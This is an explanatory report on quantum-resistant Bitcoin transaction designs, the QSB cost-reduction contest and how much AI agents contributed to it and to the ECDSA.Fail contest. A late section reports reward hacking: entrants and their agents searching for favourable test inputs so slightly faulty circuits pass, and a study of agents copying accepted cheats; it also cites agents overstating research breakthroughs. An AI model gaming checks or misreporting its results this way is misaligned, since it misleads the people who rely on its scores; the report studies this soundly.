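The Defiant separates this result from the claim of quantum resistance, which rests on StarkWare's and Levy's account of the design. A valid payment shows that the owner's intended solution works, but a thief could still have an easier one. Nobody can yet test the design against a real quantum attack, because no machine can run one.

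The full script was public from 16 July, and the coins stayed in place for 41 days. This is very weak evidence that the script had no flaw a thief with an ordinary computer could have found, because the coins were worth about $8 and few people can have known they were there. A larger, well-publicised bounty would be a better test.

Some of the promotion ignored this distinction. In a statement quoted by COIN360, StarkWare said that the transaction "holds up against an adversary running a working quantum computer". The Quantum Insider wrote that Levy had "proved that it actually works". The evidence supports the latter claim only in the sense that the network accepted the payment.

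At the Bitcoin Asia conference, Damian Chen of the Starknet Foundation, which promotes a network built on StarkWare's technology, made a broader pitch to institutions. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *No Fork Required*, he said an attacker who derived an owner's private key still couldn't move the coins out of the owner's wallet. If the design is sound, this is true of coins already locked in a QSB script. Other coins in the same wallet remain as exposed as before, apparently including the larger input in the August transaction.

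### Caveats and outside reactions

StarkWare itself said that QSB protects only coins that their owner has moved into the special script, and does not make Bitcoin as a whole quantum-safe. It also said that the method can't help an address whose public key was already visible before the move. This warning applies once a capable quantum computer exists, because an attacker could then empty the address before the owner moves the coins. Until then, the owner can still move exposed coins into QSB.

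Gizmodo points out that even coins with a hidden key are at risk during the move, because the transfer into QSB is an ordinary payment that reveals the key. It calls QSB a potentially useful emergency escape route, but advises moving coins before a quantum computer that can break the key exists. Sending the transfer privately to a miner could reduce the danger, but the owner would then have to trust the miner.

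Ben-Sasson compared the method to a lifeboat and said that it was "not a reason to relax". He and Levy still support a soft fork. But in the same announcement, he said that the work showed "the critics are wrong" about Bitcoin having an expiry date, which one $8 test can't establish. His claim that the transaction offered "psychological reassurance" is better supported, since it showed that Bitcoin's current rules allow such an experiment.

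In *First Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transaction*, Ivezic (2026) contrasts the single protected transaction with the roughly six million bitcoin that remain unprotected. QSB could not realistically close that gap. Levy writes that QSB's computing work and use of block space would not scale to Bitcoin's normal traffic, and that it doesn't cover uses such as the Lightning Network, a system for fast payments outside the blockchain.

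The two QSB transactions together take up 11,528 bytes, and a block has room for about a million virtual bytes. Even if miners included nothing else, fewer than 90 people could lock and later spend coins in the space of one block, or under 13,000 a day. Faster search software would not change these limits, but it could reduce the $320 computing bill. Three weeks after the live transaction, StarkWare and its partners opened a competition to reduce it.

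## What the competition measured and how far the cost fell

StarkWare and its partners launched the QSB challenge on 16 September 2026, inviting the public to submit faster versions of the software that prepares a QSB transaction. On 23 September StarkWare reported that 62 accepted improvements had together cut the computing cost by about 79%, from about $320 to under $67. The software almost certainly became much faster, but the exact percentage is less certain because the $320 seems to be the cost of a single run of a random search, while the $67 looks like an average.

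### How the scoring worked

The same fixed program, called the evaluator, checked every entry for correctness and scored it. An entry counted as an accepted improvement only if it passed the check and beat the best score so far. The organisers then added it to the public record. StarkWare gives its headline figures without naming the graphics processor the scores are based on, and it is unclear whether the competition offered a prize or had a closing date.

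The evaluator scored two computing tasks. They probably correspond to QSB's two kinds of search: pinning, which fixes the transaction, and the digest search, which the owner runs twice. The correctness check matters because a program that makes attempts twice as fast but misses half of the valid solutions saves nothing.

The $67 is probably an expected cost, and the organisers and entrants may not have prepared any transaction for that price. The evaluator is very unlikely to have compared entries by running complete searches. The cost fell from $320 to $67 in 62 steps, an average cut of about 2.5% per step. Luck changes the cost of a complete run by far more than that, so the organisers would have needed thousands of runs of each version to detect such a small difference reliably. It is much easier to time a fixed amount of work and multiply by the average number of attempts a transaction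 needs.

The number of accepted improvements is a poor guide to where the savings came from, because an entry that barely beat the record would count the same as one that halved the cost. The two tasks also contribute very unequally to the total.

### Converting GPU-hours into dollars

At August's price of about ten cents per GPU-hour, $67 buys about 650 GPU-hours. A hundred GPUs would finish that work in about six and a half hours, compared with 31 hours in August.

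A transaction still takes about 211 trillion attempts on average. Over 650 GPU-hours, that is about 90 million attempts per second on each GPU. The August rate was about 19 million, if that run needed an average number of attempts. The new speed is within the range that Levy gave in April, according to TMGM.

Ten cents an hour is low for a data-centre GPU, which usually rents for dollars per hour. At one dollar, the same 650 GPU-hours would cost $650, though the bill might not rise that much because a more expensive GPU would also do more work in each hour. The percentage fall doesn't depend on the rental price if the organisers used the same price and kind of GPU for both figures. If either changed between August and September, some of the 79% fall came from cheaper hardware.

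If Levy's April estimate of $75 to $150 was for three searches as long as the 48-GPU-hour pinning test, or 144 GPU-hours in total, it works out to roughly 50 cents to a dollar per GPU-hour. That is five to ten times the hourly price in August, which suggests that StarkWare used cheaper, slower cards for the live transaction. Pinning would have taken longer on those cards, so it may have made up more of the August bill than a simple comparison of hours implies.

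Even so, most of the savings must have come from the digest searches. On the same assumption, pinning would have cost $25 to $50 of the $320, so making it free would have accounted for at most $50 of the $253 reduction.

### Which starting price to use

StarkWare's $320 is the highest specific figure published for the cost before the competition. CoinMarketCap's *StarkWare Tests Quantum-Resistant BTC Transaction on Bitcoin Mainnet* reports that StarkWare spokesperson Nathan Jeffay put the GPU cost of the August transaction at roughly $150 to $200, and that the work took several hours. The fall to $67 is much larger when measured from $320 than from Jeffay's estimate.

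| Starting cost | Where the figure comes from | Fall to $67 |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | Low end of Levy's April estimate | 11% |
| $150 | High end of Levy's April estimate and low end of Jeffay's August figure | 55% |
| $200 | High end of Jeffay's August figure | 67% |
| $320 | StarkWare's figure for 3,100 GPU-hours in August | 79% |

Levy's April estimate is the weakest baseline because it predates any full run of the digest searches, which turned out to be the expensive part. COIN360 also notes that the $75 to $150 in QSB's public code repository covers only some of the search phases. Reporting an 11% fall would therefore mean comparing the cost of part of the old job with the cost of all of the new one.

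Jeffay's figure is harder to dismiss because it came from the company and referred to the finished transaction, but it doesn't fit StarkWare's later account. At ten cents per GPU-hour, $150 to $200 pays for 1,500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, well short of 3,100. The timing doesn't match either, since StarkWare would have needed nearly 400 GPUs, not about 100, to finish 3,100 GPU-hours of work in eight hours. COIN360 reports that StarkWare also described the August cost as "several hundred dollars", which fits $320 better.

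The $320 figure is the best of these baselines because it comes with a count of GPU-hours, so readers can check the price. Jeffay may have given an early, rough number. But StarkWare benefits from the higher figure, which makes the competition look more successful. The software became nearly five times cheaper to run measured against the $320, and two to three times cheaper measured against Jeffay's range.

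### Comparing one run with an average

Another problem with the August figure is that it appears to be the bill for one run, which luck could have made unusually cheap or expensive. If the two digest searches are equally hard and pinning adds a negligible amount, about one transaction in four would cost less than half the average, and about one in eleven would cost more than double. If the average is now $67, four out of five transactions would cost between $18 and $130.

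The same calculation works in reverse for August. If the true average was anywhere from about $165 to about $1,200, a $320 bill would be outside both the luckiest and the unluckiest tenth of runs. A fall to $67 would be 59% from the low end of that range and 94% from the high end. August's bill alone is therefore not enough to establish that the software became 79% cheaper.

Luck might explain the difference between StarkWare's two August figures. If Jeffay was giving the expected cost, and that average was $150 to $200, a run would cost $320 or more between 7% and 17% of the time. However, CoinMarketCap presents his figure as the cost of the actual transaction, so this explanation works only if he or the article confused the expected cost with the actual cost.

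Whether luck affects the 79% depends on how the organisers calculated it. They may have run the original software through the evaluator, found that the best entry needed 79% less computing for the same work, and applied that percentage to the $320. The percentage would then be a sound measure of the software, and only the dollar figures would depend on August's luck. Or they may have used the evaluator to calculate an expected cost of $67 and compared it with the August bill, in which case the percentage would depend on August's luck too.

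Both methods produce the same published numbers, since $67 is 79% below $320. The first seems more likely, because a competition that accepts only improvements needs a score for the starting software. The original software's score on the evaluator would show which method was used.

### The cost after the first week

At the beginning of December, CoinLab's *Fireblocks* (2026) gave a lower figure for QSB's computing cost, $59, in a comparison with a rival design costing about $3. Fireblocks, the company behind the rival design, made the comparison. CoinLab doesn't explain how Fireblocks arrived at $59, so the figure may reflect later entries in the competition or a different assumption about rental prices.

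At August's price, $59 would buy about 570 GPU-hours. The $59 is 82% below the original $320, but only 12% below the competition's first-week result, which had already cut the cost by 79%. If the $59 does come from the competition, progress slowed sharply in the ten weeks after that.

A slowdown like that would be unsurprising. StarkWare wrote the August software to get one transaction onto the network, and the first entrants probably found large savings that StarkWare had not pursued. The fast early fall in cost partly reflects how much room the original code left for improvement, so it gives little reason to expect further cuts at the same pace.

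### Costs outside the benchmark

The $67 covers only the computing. An owner also pays miners twice, once to lock coins in the QSB script and again to spend them. In the August experiment, these fees were 30,000 and 5,179 satoshis, or about $18 and $3 at CoinLab's 2 December price of about $60,000 per bitcoin.

CoinLab gives the locking script's length as 9,923 bytes. Faster search software doesn't shorten the script, so the fees stay the same while the computing cost falls. The fees would have added about 7% to the original computing cost of $320, but they add almost a third to the new cost of $67. With both fees included, the total falls by 74%, from about $341 to $88.

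These fees were also low. The owner paid about three satoshis per byte for the funding transaction and about four per virtual byte for the spending transaction. At about ten satoshis per virtual byte for both, the fees alone would reach $67, and Bitcoin's fee rates have risen well above that in busy periods. Computing would then no longer be the largest part of the cost.

The owner also has to choose the second fee before the digest searches begin. If fee rates rise during the searches, the owner can't raise the fee without pinning again. Shorter searches make this less likely, a benefit the dollar figures don't include.

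No live QSB payment prepared at the new price appears to have followed August's by early December. A benchmark can time the two searches separately, but a live payment would also test whether the software can pass each result to the next stage and assemble a transaction that the network accepts. Its cost wouldn't confirm the $67, however, because an ordinary run could easily cost a third as much or nearly twice as much. It would be more useful to publish the number of attempts alongside the GPU-hours, because dividing attempts by GPU-hours gives the software's speed regardless of luck.

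## How much of the result was the AI agents' work

On 26 September 2026, three days after StarkWare announced the 79% fall in cost, Decrypt reported that AI agents were "winning" the QSB challenge and that AI models topped its leaderboards. The public evidence supports the claim that AI models had a part in the leading entries, but not that agents beat human programmers. ECDSA.Fail, the contest that Eigen Labs had opened four months earlier, left a much fuller record of how people and agents divide this kind of work.

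### What "winning" could mean

It is unclear which models led the QSB challenge or who ran them. The organisers don't appear to have named a final winner, so "winning" refers to the standings ten days after the launch. The 62 accepted improvements could have come from dozens of entrants or from a handful who kept beating their own scores.

It is also unclear how the leaderboards credited entries. In ECDSA.Fail, each accepted entry carried the participant's name and the AI model they said they had used. The QSB challenge may have done the same, since Eigen Labs helped run both contests and this would fit Decrypt's report. Such a label doesn't show whether the model found the improvement or only wrote up a person's idea.

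People can use a coding agent in different ways. One entrant might give an agent the rules and a budget and let it submit whatever it finds. Another might choose the idea, have the agent write and time the code, and step in whenever it gets stuck. A specialist might write the important parts by hand and ask a model only to tidy them. All three entries could appear under the same model's name, but it would be fair to say the agent won only in the first case, where it worked alone.

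The organisers also had no comparison group of programmers working without AI. If nearly every entrant used an agent, the winner was bound to have used one, even if it contributed little. The starting software probably left plenty of room for improvement, so a good GPU programmer might have found many of the same savings by hand, perhaps more slowly.

The QSB challenge didn't test whether an agent could beat specialists at speeding up QSB's software, but results from other contests make it plausible. ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a programming competition with automatic scoring. It beat 804 human participants and used about $1,300 of computing. An OpenAI agent had come second in AtCoder's world tournament the previous August.

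### How ECDSA.Fail worked

ECDSA.Fail began on 30 May 2026. Entrants tried to shrink the quantum circuit for adding two points on Bitcoin's curve, and anyone with access to the code repository could take part.

Entrants typically started from a published circuit, often the current record holder, changed it, and ran a command-line tool that checked and scored the result. A promising circuit then went to the official evaluator. Eigen Labs had locked this program, so entrants could not alter the tests or the scoring rules. If an entry set a record, the organisers published its code and score, and anyone could copy it or build on it. Many participants also published notes on ideas that had failed, which saved others from repeating them.

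*ECDSA.Fail*, the paper by the contest's organisers and participants, calls this way of working open autoresearch. The name comes from autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released earlier in 2026. Karpathy's agent repeatedly changes a small piece of code, tests it within a fixed budget and keeps any change that improves the score. In the open version, many people run their own agents, with different models and methods, and share every success.

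By 26 July, when the paper's data end, participants had submitted 826 entries and cut the score by 86%. The contest's software accepted 412 entries, rejected 253 and recorded 161 as failed.

That is about 50 accepted entries a week, close to the QSB challenge's 62 in its first week, but the improvements were much smaller. If every accepted entry had made an equal cut, each would have lowered the ECDSA.Fail score by about 0.5%, compared with 2.5% in the QSB challenge. The QSB figure covers only the first week, when large savings are easiest to find, so the difference is weak evidence of which contest had the better entrants or agents.

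### What the agents did and what people did

Participants in ECDSA.Fail mostly left the coding to agents. The humans chose the goal and how much computing to use, supplied specialist knowledge, and judged whether a better score reflected a better circuit. Some participants gave an agent only a broad objective, while others wrote out each agent's role and every stage of testing.

Participants commonly organised their agents in two ways. In one, research agents proposed ideas and ran small tests of them, and an engineering agent turned the promising ones into clean code. In the other, a coordinating agent gave each worker agent a single idea to investigate and combined the findings. Some participants also had agents from different model families, such as GPT, Claude, Grok, GLM and Kimi, check one another's conclusions. "Watcher" agents read other people's entries and worked out which changes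 were worth copying.

Agents could run for long periods without help. Participants used built-in commands in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex to keep an agent proposing, writing and testing changes towards a fixed goal. Checkpoints showed whether the agent was still making progress. If it wasn't, somebody could give it more information, point it at a different problem or stop it.

People were most useful when the search stalled. An agent that keeps only changes that improve the score will discard a redesign that worsens the score before improving it. Participants sometimes told agents to rebuild a whole component and accept worse scores, or even failed tests, until the new version was ready. Several long plateaus ended when someone other than the previous leader, sometimes a newcomer, introduced a different approach.

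The largest change of approach came from human research. In 2025, Google researchers published a method for another purpose that could also save a great deal of space in the contest's circuit. No agent in the contest's records made that connection independently. Participants began using the method only after Schrottenloher adapted it to elliptic curves in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which appeared in early June. Agents then quickly implemented and refined it. During that phase, the circuit shrank from about 2,000 qubits to 1,168.

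The timing weakens this evidence against the agents. Schrottenloher's paper came out only days after the contest began, when few people had joined and nobody had built good tools for searching the literature. The agents might have found the connection with more time.

The agents did better after 26 July, when one participant's agents helped combine two ideas into a design with a different structure, which lowered the score by about another 15%. *ECDSA.Fail* presents this as the clearest case of agents contributing to a structural advance, although a person was also involved and both ideas came from earlier work.

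Most accepted entries made modest changes. The paper sorts 400 of them by their main change, based on their code because the entrants' own descriptions were often misleading. In 244 of these (61%), the main change was to remove operations that seemed to have little or no effect on the answer. Only two replaced one algorithm with another, but the rare structural changes tended to lower the score the most.

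Most of the techniques also first appeared before the contest opened to outsiders, during a period in which the code went through 882 saved changes. In the contest's 412 accepted entries, people and agents therefore mainly refined known techniques. That still took a great deal of skilled work, and agents made it possible for over a hundred people to do it in eight weeks.

The QSB challenge may well have followed a similar pattern, with a few entries making large savings and many others making small ones. Without a comparable breakdown of its 62 improvements, nobody can tell whether agents or people found the large savings.

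### How far the ECDSA.Fail record can be trusted

*ECDSA.Fail* is an account by participants, including the people who ran the contest and many who competed in it. Four of its authors work for StarkWare, and The Block reported that the company's team was among those involved. The authors had an interest in presenting the method as a success, but they also published the code, the submission history and instructions for repeating the measurements. Google researchers Craig Gidney and Tanuj Khattar reviewed drafts.

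The paper singles out six contributors, "working in collaboration with their AI agents", for key techniques and for advances that ended plateaus. They include Theodore Pender of the Starknet Foundation, the Polish academic Bartosz Naskręcki, and Gajesh Naik of Eigen Labs, who also helped organise the contest. The paper also lists "agent-identified" improvements, but the term covers anything that people and agents found, adapted or combined while working together, so an improvement with that label wasn't necessarily an agent's idea alone.

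Like the QSB challenge, the contest had no comparison group working without AI. Participants chose their own tools, starting points and budgets, and changed them during the contest. If one model's users did better than another's, they may have been more skilled, spent more or joined at a better moment. The paper therefore doesn't claim that agents caused the improvement, or estimate how far the same people would have got without them.

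There is also no full count of failures. About half of the 826 submissions succeeded, but an agent might try hundreds of ideas on its owner's computer before submitting one. The public history leaves out those private attempts, so readers can't tell from it how often an agent's ideas worked or how much computing each success took. Any public list of accepted entries in the QSB challenge would have the same limitation.

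A fair test of how much the agents contributed would give programmers of similar skill the same starting code, time and computing budget, and randomly assign some to work without agents. This is hard to do in an open contest, because entrants work on their own machines and nobody can check whether they are using AI.

### Two other cases of agents speeding up software

In September 2026, AI agents helped two people break the record for factoring an RSA challenge number. RSA is an older form of encryption that relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. The public record had been 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that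 the agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

As in the QSB challenge, the method already existed, the agents had to make it run well on graphics processors, and anyone could check the answer, in this case by multiplying the factors together. The credit is clearer here because each record has a named person and a named agent, but it is still unclear how much each contributed. Lu and Weis each used an agent made by their own employer, which benefits when the agent gets the credit.

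By July 2026 agents were also competing on SOL-ExecBench, the chipmaker Nvidia's public leaderboard for GPU code. Its scoring takes into account the fastest a particular chip could theoretically complete a task, which engineers call the "speed of light" (SOL). StarkWare's figures don't show how close the new software is to the hardware's limit, because the fall from $320 to $67 only compares it with the old software.

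### Why an automatic score suits agents

Agents produce a lot of plausible code, some of it wrong. When a program can easily test that code, mistakes do little harm because the agent can try again. The agent can also pursue many ideas at once without a person judging each one. Speeding up QSB's searches suits this approach especially well, because a faster program saves money even if nobody fully understands why it is faster.

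*ECDSA.Fail* describes a participant who used the evaluator to generate examples of good small circuits and trained a smaller AI model on them. The model stopped improving, and neither making it larger nor letting it reason for longer helped. The paper suggests that the ability to use tools and respond to test results may matter more for such tasks than training on past solutions, although one failed attempt isn't enough to establish this.

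Agents have done worse when they have had to come up with an important new idea. The research group Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, in which agents look for a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In the first version, the human-written technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way for an AI model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

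Owen and Bye distinguish this kind of research from improving a defined score, which they accept AI can already do. They answer the question in their title with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". That warning about AI's claims also applies to automatic contests, where an agent's own report of a breakthrough is weak evidence until somebody has tested the code. In ECDSA.Fail, the locked evaluator did much of that testing.

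InnovationEval's agents also had a score to aim at, so automatic scoring alone can't explain why agents do well in some tasks and badly in others. The size of the required idea probably matters more. Someone improving the QSB software could succeed by making the existing program 2% faster. InnovationEval's agents had to find something as valuable as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a new training method that human researchers had considered worth a paper. The first results also cover only that method, which may have been unusually hard to match.

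Two other tests from the same autumn are more favourable to the agents. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments for a research problem that someone else has set. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that standard with less than half the computing, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though the true advantage may have been small. A run by the model also cost about one-thirtieth as much as one by a human expert.

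In *Scientist World* (2026), AI systems tried to beat methods from published papers on ten research problems that needed relatively little computing. They beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started with a working copy of it, and in 74% when they had to design their own from scratch. The second result looks hard to reconcile with InnovationEval, but the problems may have been easier, and beating an average paper's method is different from matching one particularly good idea. The QSB challenge is closest to the version in which the AI systems started with working code.

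In ECDSA.Fail in June, people largely chose the direction of the work. TasteVal suggests that the best model may now choose experiments as well as an expert, at least when the problem and the score are fixed. Sherburn estimates that the computing advantage of leading models on TasteVal's tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Entrants in the QSB challenge in September may therefore have needed to give their agents less help than those in ECDSA.Fail, though this is a guess from a different set of tasks.

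### How entrants can game a score

An agent working towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing the intended job, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Entrants in ECDSA.Fail had an opportunity to do this and took it.

The evaluator tested each circuit on about 9,000 inputs, which it derived from a hash of the submission itself, so entrants couldn't learn the inputs first and build a circuit that handled only those. But they could change a meaningless number in the submission to get a different set of inputs. By doing this repeatedly, an entrant could find a set that a slightly faulty circuit happened to pass, or one that gave the circuit a better score.

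The best circuit of 26 July passed every official test, yet it gave wrong answers on 0.192% of 100,000 fresh inputs. At that error rate, only about one in 34 million sets of 9,024 random inputs would produce no errors, so the entrant almost certainly needed a long search to find one. A search like this was the main change in 19 of the 400 entries that the paper classified, and about half combined one with a change to the circuit.

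This was closer to exploiting a loophole than to cheating, because the rules allowed circuits that were sometimes wrong, as Google's own circuit is. The damage was also limited, because the meaningless number was 48 bits long, and even an entrant who tried every possible value could expect to hide an error rate of only about 0.4%. The paper reports a retest of 42 accepted circuits on the same 50,000 inputs, in which the large improvements remained after adjustment for errors.

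Errors matter more in a complete attack, which would need about 28 of these additions. An error rate like that of the best circuit would make about one attack in twenty fail and add about 5% to the average work, according to a rough calculation in the paper. That is small compared with the 86% improvement, but larger than the gain from many individual entries. Some of the smaller improvements in the official score shrank or disappeared once this extra work was counted.

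Tricks of this sort can spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They also went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

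An open contest creates some of the same conditions, because every accepted entry becomes an example for the next agent. Participants in ECDSA.Fail wrote reusable instructions for agents on how to search for favourable tests. But Vaid's agents worked in teams, while contest entrants are rivals with a reason to expose each other's tricks, and the people running the agents can step in. There is no public evidence that anyone cheated in the QSB challenge.

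A locked evaluator prevents the crudest forms of gaming. An agent can't rewrite the scoring program, invent a running time or get a broken program accepted by describing it convincingly. However, Vaid found that rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Even if an evaluator rejects most bad entries, agents may keep submitting them, and it may miss some.

It also can't catch a problem that its tests don't cover. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, designed its AutoResearchExam benchmark to address this weakness. Agents work on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours and can see one score as they go, but a hidden test determines their result. The hidden test should reveal whether an agent has merely adapted its solution to the visible one. The QSB challenge may have had a similar safeguard, but the organisers' public figures don't show one.

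QSB's searches are awkward to test because real solutions are rare. Even at the speed implied by the $67 figure, one GPU would need about nine days on average to solve a puzzle. The evaluator probably used an easier version of the puzzle, or data in which the organisers had hidden known solutions. A program could pass such a test and still miss some solutions in a real search.

If a program missed 5% of solutions, the owner would need to search about 5% longer, adding less than $4 to a $67 bill. A false solution would matter even less, because the owner's software can check it almost instantly before using it.

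Tuning to particular hardware could distort the result more. An agent that receives thousands of timings from one kind of GPU will favour changes that suit that chip, and those changes may speed up the software much less on other GPUs. An owner who rents whatever GPUs are cheapest might then pay more than the benchmark suggests. The organisers could check this by running the original software and the leading entry on several kinds of GPU, with puzzles that no entrant had seen.

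## Newer designs that cost less than the competition's result

Entrants in the QSB challenge could speed up Levy's search but couldn't reduce the average number of attempts, which the design fixes at about 211 trillion. In the first week of December 2026, two other teams published new designs that cost far less to use. Fireblocks, which sells custody and wallet software to financial institutions, estimates that its version requires about $3 of computing per payment. The puzzle in the version from Espresso Systems, a blockchain company, takes an average of 17 seconds to solve on a laptop.

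### Fireblocks' Post-Quantum Bitcoin

Oren Yomtov, who leads blockchain research at Fireblocks, published Post-Quantum Bitcoin (PQB) on 1 December. Like QSB, it builds on Binohash, uses three puzzles and works under Bitcoin's existing consensus rules. Changing the destination or the fee makes the check fail in PQB too, according to Coinlabs' *Fireblocks presenta PQB per Bitcoin post-quantistici* (2026). Coinlabs, an Italian site, says its articles may be AI-generated, but its main figures match those in other coverage.

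PQB's locking script is 4,696 bytes, less than half the length of QSB's. It is still too long to be represented by a hash, so the owner has to publish all of it when locking the coins. The shorter script lowers the miner's fee and may speed up the search, because the software has less to rehash for each attempt.

PQB also requires an ordinary elliptic-curve signature, which QSB doesn't. A flaw in the hash-based part could let a thief with an ordinary computer take coins secured by QSB, but with PQB the thief would still need the owner's private key. The extra signature is most useful now, while nobody has a quantum computer that can forge it and few people have examined the new script. It would add almost no protection against an attacker who had such a computer.

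The coverage of PQB doesn't break down where the saving comes from, but faster code alone is unlikely to explain it. The $3 estimate assumes eight hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. If PQB's puzzles were as hard as QSB's, the card would have to make more than seven billion attempts per second. In April's test of QSB's easiest search, each GPU made about 400 million per second.

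Easier puzzles could account for much of the difference. If PQB's three puzzles contributed equally to its claimed 128 bits of security, with nothing lost to Script's limits, each would take about 2⁴²·⁷ attempts, a tenth of what a QSB puzzle takes. If each attempt were also twice as fast, perhaps because of the shorter script, the total saving would be a factor of twenty, which is what Fireblocks reports. This is only a consistency check, and the real design may divide the work differently.

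### The security benchmark

Fireblocks says that PQB meets Level 1, NIST's lowest post-quantum category, which is benchmarked against the cipher AES-128. According to CoinLab, stealing PQB coins would take 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers, or 2⁶⁴ with Grover's algorithm. Both numbers must be for the hash-based part, because Shor's algorithm would break the ordinary signature in far fewer steps.

If the claim is right, a thief would need about a thousand times as many attempts against PQB as against QSB, which has 118 bits of security, so PQB would be both cheaper and stronger. This is possible because QSB loses 20 of the 138 bits its puzzles could supply. A design that loses fewer bits can use easier puzzles and still be more secure.

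Fireblocks applied the benchmark itself. Daodu (2026), in *What Bitcoin's New Quantum-Resistant Transactions Mean for Holders*, reports that nobody has independently verified the result. The company has also sent a PQB payment on mainnet, in block 975,838. Like StarkWare's payment in August, this shows only that the network accepts the script.

The payment had to go directly to a miner because PQB also breaks the relay rules. MARA updated Slipstream to accept such transactions. Fireblocks released the code as a command-line tool and a programming library, but Daodu found no wallet that supports it yet.

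According to Coinlabs, Fireblocks classes the whole repository as unaudited research code in its security notice and says that PQB isn't a Fireblocks product or meant for holding real funds. The company also excludes PQB from the programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, which removes one incentive for the scrutiny a new design needs.

### What the $3 pays for

Fireblocks' $3 for eight hours is about $0.38 per GPU-hour, nearly four times the $0.10 implied by StarkWare's August figures, so the two teams' dollar costs aren't directly comparable. PQB's eight hours would cost $0.80 at StarkWare's price, and the roughly 650 GPU-hours behind the competition's $67 would cost about $244 at Fireblocks' price.

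Comparing GPU-hours doesn't solve the problem, because an RTX 4090 may do as much in one hour as StarkWare's unnamed cards do in several. PQB looks about 22 times cheaper than the competition's result in dollars and appears to use about 81 times fewer GPU-hours.

Fireblocks' own comparison, $3 against $59 for QSB, is more reliable if the company used the same card and price for both. The $59 would then pay for about 157 hours on an RTX 4090, and the card would have to make about 370 million attempts per second. The competition's result implies about 90 million per second on StarkWare's cards, so the RTX 4090 would be about four times as fast. It would also cost about four times as much per hour. The $59 and the $67 may therefore be the costs of running almost the same software on different hardware, in which case the lower figure isn't evidence that the competition made further progress after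 its first week.

Miners' fees also make the total saving smaller than the headline figure. At the fee rate StarkWare paid to lock its coins, a PQB locking transaction would cost about $9, compared with $18 for QSB. If spending the coins costs the same $3 in both designs, a complete payment costs about $15 with PQB and $80 with QSB. PQB is then about five times cheaper, and computing makes up a fifth of its cost.

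### Espresso's two versions

Espresso Systems announced Practical Quantum Safe Bitcoin (PQSB) on 4 December. Yale professor Ben Fisch runs the company, and Benedikt Bünz of New York University is its chief scientist. The team put its paper and software in a public repository, *PQSB*.

The owner first moves coins into what Espresso calls a vault. To spend them, the owner uses a computer to search for the answer to a puzzle tied to the intended transaction, as in QSB. The owner must also supply an ordinary signature, as in PQB. A vault allows only one payment, so any money left over has to go into a new vault.

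Espresso built two versions. The faster one breaks the relay rules, so it has to go directly to a miner. Ordinary nodes relay the other, which *Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin in 20 Seconds, With One Catch* (Stone, 2026) calls the standard version.

The 17-second figure is for the faster version. Espresso ran it five times on an M3 MacBook Pro, using a local test network, and timed only the puzzle. Because the search is random, five runs give only a rough average. If the step is a single search, the true average could plausibly be between 8 and 52 seconds. Either way, the search is short enough for the owner to set the miner's fee just before sending.

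For the standard version, Espresso reports 147 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 5090 for a mainnet payment. At the default strength, Stone gives much shorter times of about one second on a high-end Nvidia card and 73 seconds on the M3 laptop's graphics chip. A search is very unlikely to take 147 times the average by chance, so the mainnet payment probably used a stronger setting, or the longer time includes other work.

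At a dollar per GPU-hour, the 147-second search costs about four cents. Espresso put the network fees for its test at about $2, roughly fifty times as much. Spending the coins in a standard payment takes about 1,100 virtual bytes. Locking them should take little more space than an ordinary payment, because the relay rules accept a custom script only if it stays behind a hash or similar commitment until the coins are spent. Locking and spending together would take about a ninth of the space of QSB's two transactions.

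### How much security the standard version gives up

Coins in a vault have about 150 bits of security, according to Stone. Security drops when the owner broadcasts a payment and reveals the secrets. For this stage, Espresso gives 124 bits for the faster version and 88 for the standard one, against an attacker using ordinary computers. These figures presumably leave out the ordinary signature, which this attacker would also have to forge.

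The 36-bit gap makes the standard version about 69 billion times easier to attack than the faster version. At 10²¹ attempts per second, about the speed of all Bitcoin mining, a search of 2⁸⁸ attempts would take three and a half days. A thief who had only until the next block would have about a 1 in 500 chance of success. At the same speed, attacking the faster version would take nearly 700 million years.

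Mining chips can't run this search, so a real attacker would be much slower. Grover's algorithm would cut 2⁸⁸ attempts to about 2⁴⁴ steps, but one quantum computer would need about 200 days to run them, even at a very generous million steps per second. Extra machines help so little that finishing within ten minutes would take almost 900 million of them. The standard version looks safe enough for a payment that confirms promptly, though its safety margin is much smaller than those of the other designs.

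The weaker version waits in the public mempool, where anyone watching can see its secrets, and a payment with too low a fee could stay there for days. The faster version has much more protection against such an observer, but it normally goes to a miner privately.

Based on mining rewards, Espresso's paper estimates that forging a payment would cost more than the value of all the bitcoin that will ever exist. Stone quotes the paper's description of this as "an estimate of scale, not a proof". The estimate easily holds at 124 bits. At 88 bits, if an attempt cost no more than one mining hash, a forgery would cost about as much as miners earn from 520 blocks, which is about 1,600 bitcoin, or $97 million. Attempts on graphics processors would cost far more than mining hashes, so the real figure should be higher, but how much higher depends on how efficient a purpose-built machine could be.

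### Comparing the designs

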